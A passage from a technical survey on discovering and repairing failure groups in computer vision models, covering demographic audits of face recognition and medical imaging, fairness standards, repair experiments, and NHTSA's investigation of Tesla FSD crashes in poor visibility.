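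Weather was not on the study's list, so the results can't support or rule out a limit on driving in fog. A team could easily add it, and could take the labels from weather records instead of CLIP, but would then have to reconsider leaving out small pedestrians. The researchers excluded them because CLIP labels tiny, blurred figures badly and because size would otherwise dominate the results. If fog mainly hides distant people, though, excluding small pedestrians would remove many of the people fog affects.

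A fixed list also can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to include, such as the rail tracks and road barriers in Csurka and colleagues' results, but every group it finds already has a name. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the celebrity photos, Domino's top group contained 64% of the model's errors and had descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". A developer could do little with such a description, whereas "women in hats" is clear enough to act on.

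### Locating failures at particular objects

Fog may hide only some of the pedestrians in a photo, which is a reason to judge objects one by one, as Zhang et al. do. In their method, GH-ESD, a language model first lists likely difficulties for the task, such as "bicycle at night". They add more from automatic captions of parts of the test images. They then ask a vision-language model whether each object fits a description, and use the relative strength of "yes" and "no" to give a score between 0 and 1.

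To test a description, GH-ESD takes the objects that score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It moves a window along the sorted list and fits a line in each window relating the score to the model's error. It keeps the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. This slope needs careful interpretation because a window may contain as few as five objects, and the steepest of many lines can be steep by chance. A second version requires a statistically significant rank correlation between score and error. It did about as well, and its results held up after a correction for testing many descriptions.

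Zhang et al. also built a benchmark, GESD, from more than 12,000 photos of everyday scenes, streets and faces. They collected the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, and three experts defined 42 failure groups, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the groups. For detection, GH-ESD returned groups in which an average of 73% of the ten top-ranked objects belonged to the right failure group. The average was 63% for HiBug2, which describes groups by combinations of tags.

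The method did clearly better when it scored objects individually. For "faces partially hidden by objects", 80% of the top ten results were right when it scored each face, compared with 60% when it scored whole photos. In a photo of a crowd, one missed face can have little effect on the photo's score because the detector finds many others.

GH-ESD relies heavily on what the language model suggests in advance. It scored 62% with only those suggestions and 21% with only the ideas drawn from the photos. It is therefore closer to a fixed list than it first appears, although a language model writes the list and the method can extend it.

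Zhang et al. also made the benchmark tidier than real data by replacing all errors outside the 42 groups with correct answers. It is of little use for judging performance in bad weather because its dedicated driving photos come from KITTI, a dataset that Sakaridis and colleagues describe as dominated by normal conditions.

Testing whether errors rise with the strength of a condition could still improve a limit such as "not in fog". A company could replace the score with measured visibility and count missed pedestrians at each level, comparing people at the same distance and in similar light. Suppose its detector misses 2% of pedestrians when visibility is 300 metres, 3% at 150 metres and 15% at 75 metres. If the company considers 3% acceptable, it could bar driving when visibility falls below 150 metres and keep its cars running in light fog. The cars would then need to measure visibility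 without relying on the detector.

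## Audits across groups of people and patients

A company can stop its self-driving cars from operating in fog, but not from encountering particular groups of pedestrians. To find groups of people for whom a model fails, auditors usually list attributes such as sex, age and skin tone, and measure the model's error rate for each. This can only find gaps between the listed groups, and the attribute that defines a group may not be what causes the errors.

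### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. In two existing test sets, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The table gives the share of faces that each program mislabelled in April and May 2017.

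| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's overall error would have been much lower on IJB-A, an older US government benchmark. Only 4.4% of the people in it were darker-skinned women, and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's error rate within each group had stayed the same, its overall error on that mix would have been about 5%.

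The results for Face++ show why auditors should also check combinations of attributes. The program mislabelled 16.5% of darker-skinned people and 4.7% of lighter-skinned people, but almost all of the difference came from errors on women. It did equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men. A company that collected more photos of darker-skinned people in general would have spent much of its effort on men, for whom the program already worked.

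The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 portraits from South Africa, which were consistent in quality and included people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else. So picture quality can't explain the whole gap, but the researchers don't conclude that skin tone alone does. Darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

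These error rates are out of date. Microsoft quickly improved its program's results for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

A face recognition program calculates how similar the faces in two photos are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. It can match photos of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a missed match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

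The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit voluntarily. Its test for false matches, described in *FRTE Demographics*, compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000.

The Federation of American Scientists summarises the results as of March 2025. For the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The most accurate algorithm falsely matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Missed matches varied much less between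 groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps remained in newer results as of September 2026.

The two kinds of error also tend to have different causes. NIST links missed matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. False match rates differ between groups even in excellent photos, possibly because some groups were rare in the training data. Better lighting at a border might therefore reduce missed matches among dark-skinned travellers without narrowing the gap in false matches.

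Many systems compare one photo with a whole database, or gallery, so each search has many chances of a false match. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) estimates the number of false matches by multiplying three quantities: how many people from each group the operator searches for, how often members of the groups falsely match each other, and how many members of each group are in the gallery.

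In one of his examples, the gallery holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is one in 100,000 within the first group, one in 10 million within the second, and zero between them. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, the expected number of false matches is

first group: 1,000 × 20,000 × 0.00001 = 200

second group: 1,000 × 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 8

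The first group makes up a fifth of the gallery but accounts for 96% of the false matches. If it made up 80,000 of the 100,000 people, the same algorithm would produce 800 false matches among its members. An audit of the algorithm alone can't predict this harm, because it also depends on whose photos the police or a shop put in the gallery.

### Skin cancer

In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin-disease models on 656 photos of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, using laboratory results to identify which lesions were cancerous. One model, DeepDerm, detected 69% of the cancers on the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types and 23% of those on the two darkest. Another, ModelDerm, detected 41% and 12%. Each group contained only about 50 cancers, but differences this large are very unlikely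 to be due to chance.

The third model came closest to performing equally on light and dark skin, but it missed most cancers on both, so it would have been of little use to a patient with cancer.

The researchers had matched patients with the lightest and darkest skin by type of diagnosis, age and sex, so differences in these are unlikely to explain the gap. Dermatologists who looked at the same photos also did worse on dark skin, so a hospital can't assume a doctor will catch the cancers that a model misses there. The cancers may have been harder to see in those photos, the dermatologists may have had less experience with dark skin, or both. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so a hospital that buys a newer one would have to test it separately.

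### Pedestrians

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern had people label the skin tone of pedestrians in BDD100K, the driving dataset that Singh and colleagues also used. Detectors did worse on pedestrians with darker skin, and neither time of day nor being partly hidden explained the difference.

*Bias Behind the Wheel*, a larger study by Xinyue Li and colleagues published in 2025, tested eight detectors on photos with about 20,000 labels for age, 16,000 for gender and 3,500 for skin tone. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and at night they missed women more often than men. An earlier version from 2023 reported a gap of about 7.5 points between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians, but the 2025 version emphasizes age.

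Neither study shows how often a car would hit someone. Both tested research models on single photos, whereas a car gets many chances to detect the same child and can also use radar or lidar. Because of the gap in detecting children, a car company should test its own complete system with children at realistic distances, for long enough to see whether the misses persist.

### The chest-drain case

A harmful failure group can be unrelated to age, sex or skin tone, as in the example of ink marks beside skin lesions. When air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses, doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Most of the X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung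 also showed a drain.

The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since doctors had already found and treated the problem in those with a drain.

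An audit by sex could easily miss this. Suppose that 80% of both men and women with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and that a model detects 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 50% of those without. For each sex, it detects

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

The audit finds no gap. If the hospital then uses the model on untreated patients in its emergency department, the model will miss half of the collapsed lungs.

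The same hidden group can create a gap in detection between men and women. If only 60% of the women had a drain, the model would detect 77% of their collapsed lungs, compared with 86% for men. The hospital might respond by collecting more X-rays of women. But if most of those also showed drains, the model could keep missing untreated patients of both sexes.

To find this group, someone had to know how doctors treat a collapsed lung and then check the X-rays for drains. Hospitals can look for similar problems by asking what happens to patients between falling ill and being scanned, and which signs of treatment appear in the image.

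### What a gap proves about fairness

A gap shows that the model makes more errors on one group in that test, but not why. Children, for example, are smaller than adults and so cover fewer pixels at the same distance. A company could compare children with adults who cover the same number of pixels. If the gap disappeared, size would be the likely cause, and a sharper camera might help more than extra training photos of children.

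This explanation would not make the detector fair to children, because they will still be small when they cross the road. Knowing the cause of a gap helps in choosing a repair, but the decision to release depends on the errors people will face in use. The company might have to slow its cars near schools whatever the cause.

The group labels can also be wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and NIST uses country of birth as a rough substitute for race. The Federation of American Scientists points out that lighting changes how dark a person's skin looks in a photo. A performance gap between skin tones may therefore be partly due to lighting, and this may be true of the Cityscapes results.

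Mislabeled identities can distort NIST's results too. If two visa photos of one person carry different names, an algorithm that correctly matches them appears to make a false match. Even a few such errors can matter when the target is one false match in 33,000. These errors may be more common in some countries' records than in others, and the cameras may also differ between countries.

When groups are small, the largest measured gaps between them are unreliable. NIST divides people into 50 groups by region, age and sex, and one of its measures is the ratio of the worst group's false match rate to the best group's. If an algorithm treated all 50 groups alike, with 10 false matches expected in each, the worst group would typically have about 18 by chance and the best about 4, a ratio of more than four. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the ratio of 358 that NIST found for the most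 accurate algorithm, but the true ratio could be well above or below 358.

People also disagree about how large the gaps are outside NIST's tests. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation's researchers that in practice its false match rates differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. That is far below the factor of 23, but the company is describing its own product. The Federation also cites some evidence that the gaps grow as photos get worse. If so, tests on good portraits would understate the gaps in searches with surveillance photos.

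Some gaps can be reduced. The Federation followed eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their algorithms to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their relative gaps by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's widened. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, so other algorithms' higher rates for East Asians are not an unavoidable result of how those faces look. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps are also shrinking among the newest algorithms for a related task, estimating people's ages from photos. A developer can hardly call its own gap inevitable when competitors have a much smaller one on the same test.

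### Which error harms whom

A model can be equally accurate for two groups of patients and still harm them differently. If a skin-cancer model misses cancers in one group and raises false alarms in the other, both groups may have the same error rate, but the first faces late treatment and the second faces unnecessary biopsies. An audit should therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately for each group.

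In face recognition, the harm from an error also depends on how the system is used. When NIST announced its 2019 study, it noted that a missed match may only mean that someone has to try again to unlock a phone. A false match lets a stranger into the phone, which harms its owner. In a police search, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but it harms a missing child the police are trying to find.

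The group with the worst results can change with the kind of error. Women usually have higher false match rates than men. But when Grother looked at searches for people whose gallery photos were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 22.3% of the males and 15.5% of the females. An agency that searches for missing children would care most about this result, while a shop that looks for known shoplifters should worry more about false matches.

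### Two standards of fairness

One standard requires equal error rates. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, from 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a well-known version, which requires each group to have the same rate of false positives and the same rate of missed cases. A second standard, called minimax fairness, asks for the best attainable result for the worst-served group. In symbols, the developer chooses the model f that minimises

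max over g of e_g(f)

where e_g(f) is the model's error rate on group g.

Suppose a hospital can choose between three skin-cancer models that raise equally few false alarms:

| Model | Cancers missed, lighter skin | Cancers missed, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 8% | 14% |

Only Y has equal error rates, but Z is best by the minimax standard. A developer could make X's miss rates match Y's by ignoring about one in six of its correct cancer warnings for lighter-skinned patients. This would harm those patients without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

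Levelling down also happens in practice. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow et al., 2022) found that existing methods for making image classifiers fairer often worsened results for every group, especially the best-served. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang et al., 2022) compared nine methods and found that those that equalised performance did so by making it worse for all groups.

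Defenders of equality can reply that they never meant to approve a model like Y. They can add a rule that excludes any model if another is better for one group and no worse for the rest. This rules out Y, because X is better for lighter-skinned patients and as good for darker-skinned ones. X and Z remain, and a preference for smaller gaps favours Z.

They can also argue that pressure to close gaps often leads to better models. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race Age Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports NIST's finding that, in searches of a gallery, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. This shows that a buyer need not always give up accuracy to get a smaller gap. It doesn't prove that closing a gap improves accuracy, since skilled developers may do well on both.

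A third reply is that some harms depend on how a person's treatment compares with other people's. If nearly all false matches in a shop fall on Black customers, staff may come to treat Black customers in general as suspects, and reducing the total number of false matches might not repair that. This is a good reason to care about the gap itself, but not to close it by accusing more innocent white customers, since the shop could stop using the system instead.

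The minimax standard permits a large gap if nobody can do better for the worst-served group, and what counts as "attainable" depends on how hard the developer has tried. A company that collected few photos of cancer on dark skin could claim that a 20% miss rate is the best its data allow. A regulator would have to ask what the company could have achieved with more data. Applying the standard can also make results much worse for everyone else. A model that missed 19% of cancers on darker skin and 18% on lighter skin would rank above X, even though the miss rate would fall by only one point for darker skin and rise by 13 points for lighter skin.

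The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one face recognition algorithm has a false match rate of one in a million for its best-served group and one in 20,000 for its worst-served. A second has rates of one in 5,000 and one in 1,000. The second looks fairer by the ratio between groups, which is 5, compared with 50 for the first. But the first has a lower false match rate in both groups, and the absolute difference between its rates is much smaller. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners which found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. A buyer should therefore ask for each group's error rates and the number of people each rate is based on, rather than a single fairness score.

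Both standards also depend on which groups the auditor compares. If the auditor compares patients only by sex, a model that misses half of the untreated collapsed lungs can meet both standards.

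## Repair experiments: does acting on a named group work?

A hospital that learns its model misses untreated collapsed lungs could leave the model unchanged and have a radiologist read those patients' X-rays first. This can't make the model worse for other patients, but the hospital doesn't know in advance which X-rays show a collapsed lung. It can only see which ones show no chest drain, so it would have to send all of those to the radiologist. In an emergency department, that could be nearly every X-ray. A car company can more easily switch from cameras to another sensor in snow, because it can tell when it is snowing.

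The alternative is to retrain the model, which requires more knowledge of the group and can also change the model's answers on any image outside it.

### What each repair requires

The simplest repair is to collect more images of the group, label them and add them to the training data. The developer needs a description clear enough to search with, because a random sample would contain few images of a rare group.

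If there are too few real images, the developer can generate more. One way is to edit real photos, for example by adding snow to a street while leaving the pedestrians in place so that the labels still apply. This works only if the generator can add the feature without changing anything that affects the correct label.

Group-weighted training needs no new images, but the developer has to know which group each training image belongs to. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1% of the images has little influence. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which instead looks for

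minimum over θ of (maximum over g of L_g(θ))

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L_g is the average loss on the training images in group g. This is the minimax standard of fairness applied to training loss. In practice, each group has a weight. After each training step, the algorithm multiplies the weight by exp(η × L_g), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence.

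This method can fail when a large network fits every training image, including those in the rare group. The training losses are then all close to zero, even though the model still fails on new images from that group. According to the conference version of the paper, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, the method needs stricter limits than usual on how closely the network fits its training data, such as stopping training early. With those limits, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

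Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. The earlier layers turn an image into features, and the last layer combines these into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that rely on backgrounds often still learn the features of the object itself, which a new last layer can use better. The standard version of this method needs group labels only for a separate, smaller set of images.

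This repair fails if the network never learned the right features. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested it on a network that was pretrained on a large image collection and classified birds partly by their backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 95.7%. On a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to only 19%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71%.

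Some repairs don't need a named group. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, retrain the last layer with extra weight on whichever images the model predicts poorly. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, found that balancing the classes alone sometimes produced a significant gain. So a better score after a repair doesn't show that the diagnosis helped. The developer also has to compare the repair with one that uses the same amount of randomly chosen data, or with the same retraining without the group labels.

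### Collecting images: targeted and random choices

*HiBug2* reports such a comparison for three tasks: classifying five kinds of bear, locating people's joints in photos, and detecting cars and pedestrians. The researchers found failure groups in one set of images, chose extra training images from a second set and measured the results on a third. The table gives overall scores out of 100, averaged over five runs.

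| Training data | Bears | Joints | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 82.2 | 65.1 |
| With extra images chosen at random | 81.7 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| With as many extra images from failure groups | 83.9 | 83.9 | 68.3 |
| Number of extra images | 500 | 1,240 | 500 |

For bears, random images produced 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained, so most of the improvement came from having more data. For cars and pedestrians, they produced only 0.4 of 3.2 points. In all three tasks, targeting the failure groups added a further 1.0 to 2.8 points, which is good evidence that these groups can help a developer decide what to collect. But these are overall scores, so they don't show which groups improved. The program also drew on a long ranked list of groups (it had found 1,086 for the bear classifier), so the experiment doesn't test whether acting on a single diagnosis works.

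A smaller experiment did repair a single group, white teddy bears sitting down. Training the bear classifier further on 20 photos of them raised its accuracy on the group from 50.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on failure groups that shared a feature with it, such as other white objects, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the remaining failure groups. If accuracy on all other images fell as much as it did on those remaining groups, the repair would lower overall accuracy unless the repaired group made up more than about 9% of the images.

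The researchers did not run a comparison with 20 random photos, and they measured the gain on the same images they had used to find the group. All 20 training photos showed teddy bears, so the model may simply have learned to answer "teddy bear" more often. The original model had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears, so a fair test would include polar bears.

### Giving a group more weight

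Zhang et al. used their discovery method, GH-ESD, to identify bicycles partly hidden by a person as a failure group for an object detector. They then repaired the detector by training it further on 3,252 photos containing bicycles. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds objects accurately with few false alarms. The score for bicycles was 27.2 before the repair, 28.6 after ordinary further training, and 33.6 after group-weighted training on the same photos.

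More data can't explain the extra five points, but something other than the named group might. The group-weighted version used a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, five times as high as the ordinary version's. Zhang et al. also split the photos of each kind of object by whether they probably contained a partly hidden bicycle, and started all the resulting groups with equal weight. This could have given bicycles more influence overall, much as balancing the classes would.

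The weights probably stayed close to equal. With the published settings, training took about 2,000 steps. Even if one group's loss had been 1 higher than another's at every step, its weight would have grown by only about 2% relative to the other's. Zhang et al. could test whether the name mattered by repeating the training with a random split of the photos instead of the partly hidden bicycles. They give no score for those bicycles or for other kinds of object.

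Another experiment used failure groups to choose images for last-layer retraining. On a set of bird photos, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% with groups from GH-ESD and 89.8% with groups from Domino. This difference is well within the variation between runs. On a blond-hair recognition task, the figures were 88.2% and 82.7%. The choice of discovery method therefore mattered only for the hair task. Neither comparison included images chosen at random.

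### Generated and edited images

*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits real training photos to show the features of a failure group, then uses a vision-language model to discard images that lack the feature or no longer fit their label. In one test, a network that sorted photos into ten kinds of object did poorly on pink objects and fabric textures. Adding 100 generated images to 10,400 real ones raised its overall accuracy from 71.8% to 74.1%. Adding 100 from the best untargeted method raised it to about 73%, so targeting and better filtering together added about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues did not test adding 100 real photos chosen at random.

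Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.8% on pink objects and from 65.9% to 75.6% on fabric. It did not change on photos with rocks in the background, which the repair did not target. These gains may rest on very few images. The percentages for pink objects are consistent with a set of 103 photos, where the model got five more right after the repair. Those for fabric are consistent with a set of as few as 41, where it got four more right. Retraining the same network from a different random start could change that many answers. The researchers also measured the gains on the photos they had used to find the groups. When a group is chosen for its low score, that score is often low partly by chance, so it tends to rise after retraining even if the repair does nothing.

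Alavi's experiments show larger gains from targeting. He pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some photos, so that the background and watermark usually matched the type of bird in training. These are shortcuts, features that predict the answer in training but may not do so in use. The repair changes the shortcut in the training photos, for example by putting a water bird on land. Edits chosen by testing which ones affected the model raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%, while randomly chosen edits on the same budget raised it to 76.3%. Some of the possible edits were useless, such as flipping the photo, so the random edits don't show what adding more ordinary photos would achieve.

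These edits were exact because Alavi had assembled the photos from separate parts. With an image generator, the same approach reached only 78.9%, hardly better than random exact edits. The generator rarely damaged the bird, but it often failed to change the background from land to water or from water to land. On photos of faces, the generated edits didn't help. A company can therefore diagnose a failure correctly and still get little benefit from generated images.

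Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, found that random images improved a model more than targeted images did. Sarkar trained the model to classify simple shapes but planted two faults in the training set: each shape always appeared in the same horizontal positions, and most orientations were missing. Targeted images raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, while an equal number of random images raised it to 82.4%. The random images came from a balanced collection in which every position and orientation was common, so Sarkar treats them as an ideal that developers can't usually reach. A company with such a collection may not need a diagnosis to choose training images. Targeting is more useful when the group is rare in the available data.

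### When one repair causes another failure

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on others. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds with another object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model has to classify the car as an urban or country type. In training, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time.

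The table gives accuracy on a mix of images like the training set, and how many points it drops when the background, the object or both are misleading.

| Training method | Usual mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
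| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When group DRO had labels only for the background, accuracy on images with a misleading object fell from 86.4% to 69.1%. Last-layer retraining showed a milder version of the same pattern. With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO narrowed all the gaps, but partly by lowering accuracy on the usual mix. On images with only a misleading background, the gap shrank even though accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, so a team that tracks only the gap would count this as an improvement.

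The last row shows Li and colleagues' own remedy. It trains a separate last layer for each way of altering the images, such as swapping the background, and another component that estimates which of these layers to trust for a new image. It doesn't need a label for each image, but the developer has to know which shortcuts exist and how to alter them.

Alavi explains why one repair can cause another failure. Suppose the car adds 2 points of evidence for the right answer. The background adds 3 points if it matches the car and subtracts 3 if it misleads, and the object likewise adds or subtracts 2.5. The model is right if the total is above zero. With a matching background and a misleading object, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the model is right. A repair that removes the background's influence also removes what was offsetting the misleading object, so the total falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and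 the model is wrong.

When both shortcuts mislead, the same repair raises the total from −3.5 to −0.5. In a simplified mathematical model, Alavi proves that removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can make other groups worse. His results on bird photos fit this pattern. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off, but would first have to measure both groups.

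On UrbanCars, exact edits for both shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%. Alavi also reran last-layer retraining with group labels and got 86.9%, whereas Li and colleagues' results imply no more than about 45%. Training details evidently matter a lot, so a company can't assume a published repair will work equally well on its own model.

Sarkar reports a similar effect in segmentation. A repair that penalised the model for reacting to the background and the direction of light made its errors depend much more on the camera angle. But the model was nearly perfect by then, so the new dependence may concern very small errors.

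### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repairs the wrong group. One of their models judged whether people in photos were wearing lipstick. Few of the photos showed people with red or yellow hair, but the model did unusually badly only on those with yellow hair. Adding generated images of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.1 points. Adding images of people with red hair slightly lowered accuracy on that group, by 0.8 points, but raised overall accuracy. A team that looked only at the average might therefore have concluded that it had found the right group.

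A diagnosis can also miss part of the problem. Xu and colleagues found that another lipstick model had failures involving red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. Adding images for all three reduced the number of failure groups from ten to four. Adding only images of sad faces left seven groups, and accuracy on sad faces stayed below the overall average, apparently because of errors linked to hair colour.

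Misunderstanding what determines the right answer can do more damage. Alavi simulated edits that replaced the bird with one of the other type but kept the old label. When 5% of the edited photos were mislabeled this way and the repair covered only the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The hospital equivalent would be an editing program that removes the chest drain from an X-ray but also erases the signs of the collapsed lung, while the label still says the lung has collapsed.

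A company can test a diagnosis before repairing the model. It can check the description on fresh images, and it can also edit the suspected feature in a few photos to see whether the model's answer changes. Alavi found that the editing test needs a comparison with harmless edits of the same kind, such as swapping one land background for another. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 sham causes without this comparison and none with it.

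### What to measure again before release

Evaluators should test the repaired model on real images of the group that they did not use to find or repair the failure. They should also check for new false detections. A detector trained on thousands of extra examples of pedestrians in snow may miss fewer of them but start making the car brake for snowdrifts.

The team then has to check the other groups it knows about, including people and conditions on which the old model did well. Showing that nothing got worse can take many images. Suppose the old model gets 5% of a group wrong, and the team wants to rule out an increase of one percentage point at the 95% confidence level. If the true error rate hasn't changed, the team needs about 5,900 images per model to have an 80% chance of doing so when it tests the models on different images. If it tests both on the same images and their results differ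 on 2% of them, it needs only about 1,200. The team also has to review any limits on use that it based on the old model's failures, because the new model may fail elsewhere.

Finally, the team should recalculate the overall score for the place where the system will run. If a repair cuts missed pedestrians from 20% to 10% in snow but raises them from 1% to 1.2% in clear weather, overall error falls only where snow makes up more than about 2% of the images.

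## Records of systems in use: driving and face recognition

Once a system is in use, people learn about its failures from crashes, complaints and wrongful searches rather than from test images. Regulators often have only a handful of cases to judge whether the failures form a failure group and what caused them. Unlike a test on single photos, each case shows what harm the error did and whether a person or the rest of the system corrected it.

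### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering about 2.4 million vehicles. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

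Glare, fog and dust don't look alike, but they all make it hard for a camera to see. This matters more for FSD, which relies on cameras alone, than for systems that also use radar or lidar. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. By then the investigation covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles.

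The agency had also changed its description of the suspected defect. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, whereas NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a failure to detect that visibility has become poor and to warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

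Under the new description, Tesla might instead fix the defect by warning drivers earlier, even if FSD's vision in glare does not improve. A camera blinded by low sun may be acceptable in a driver-assistance system if the driver has enough time to take over.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. It later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Nine crashes are too few to predict how often the update would help in future. If they were a random sample, the true share of crashes it might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns extend to the updated software.

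There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

### What the regulator asked Tesla to measure

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. In several of them, the agency asks for the figures needed to measure a performance gap.

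| What NHTSA asked for | What it could help establish |
|---|---|
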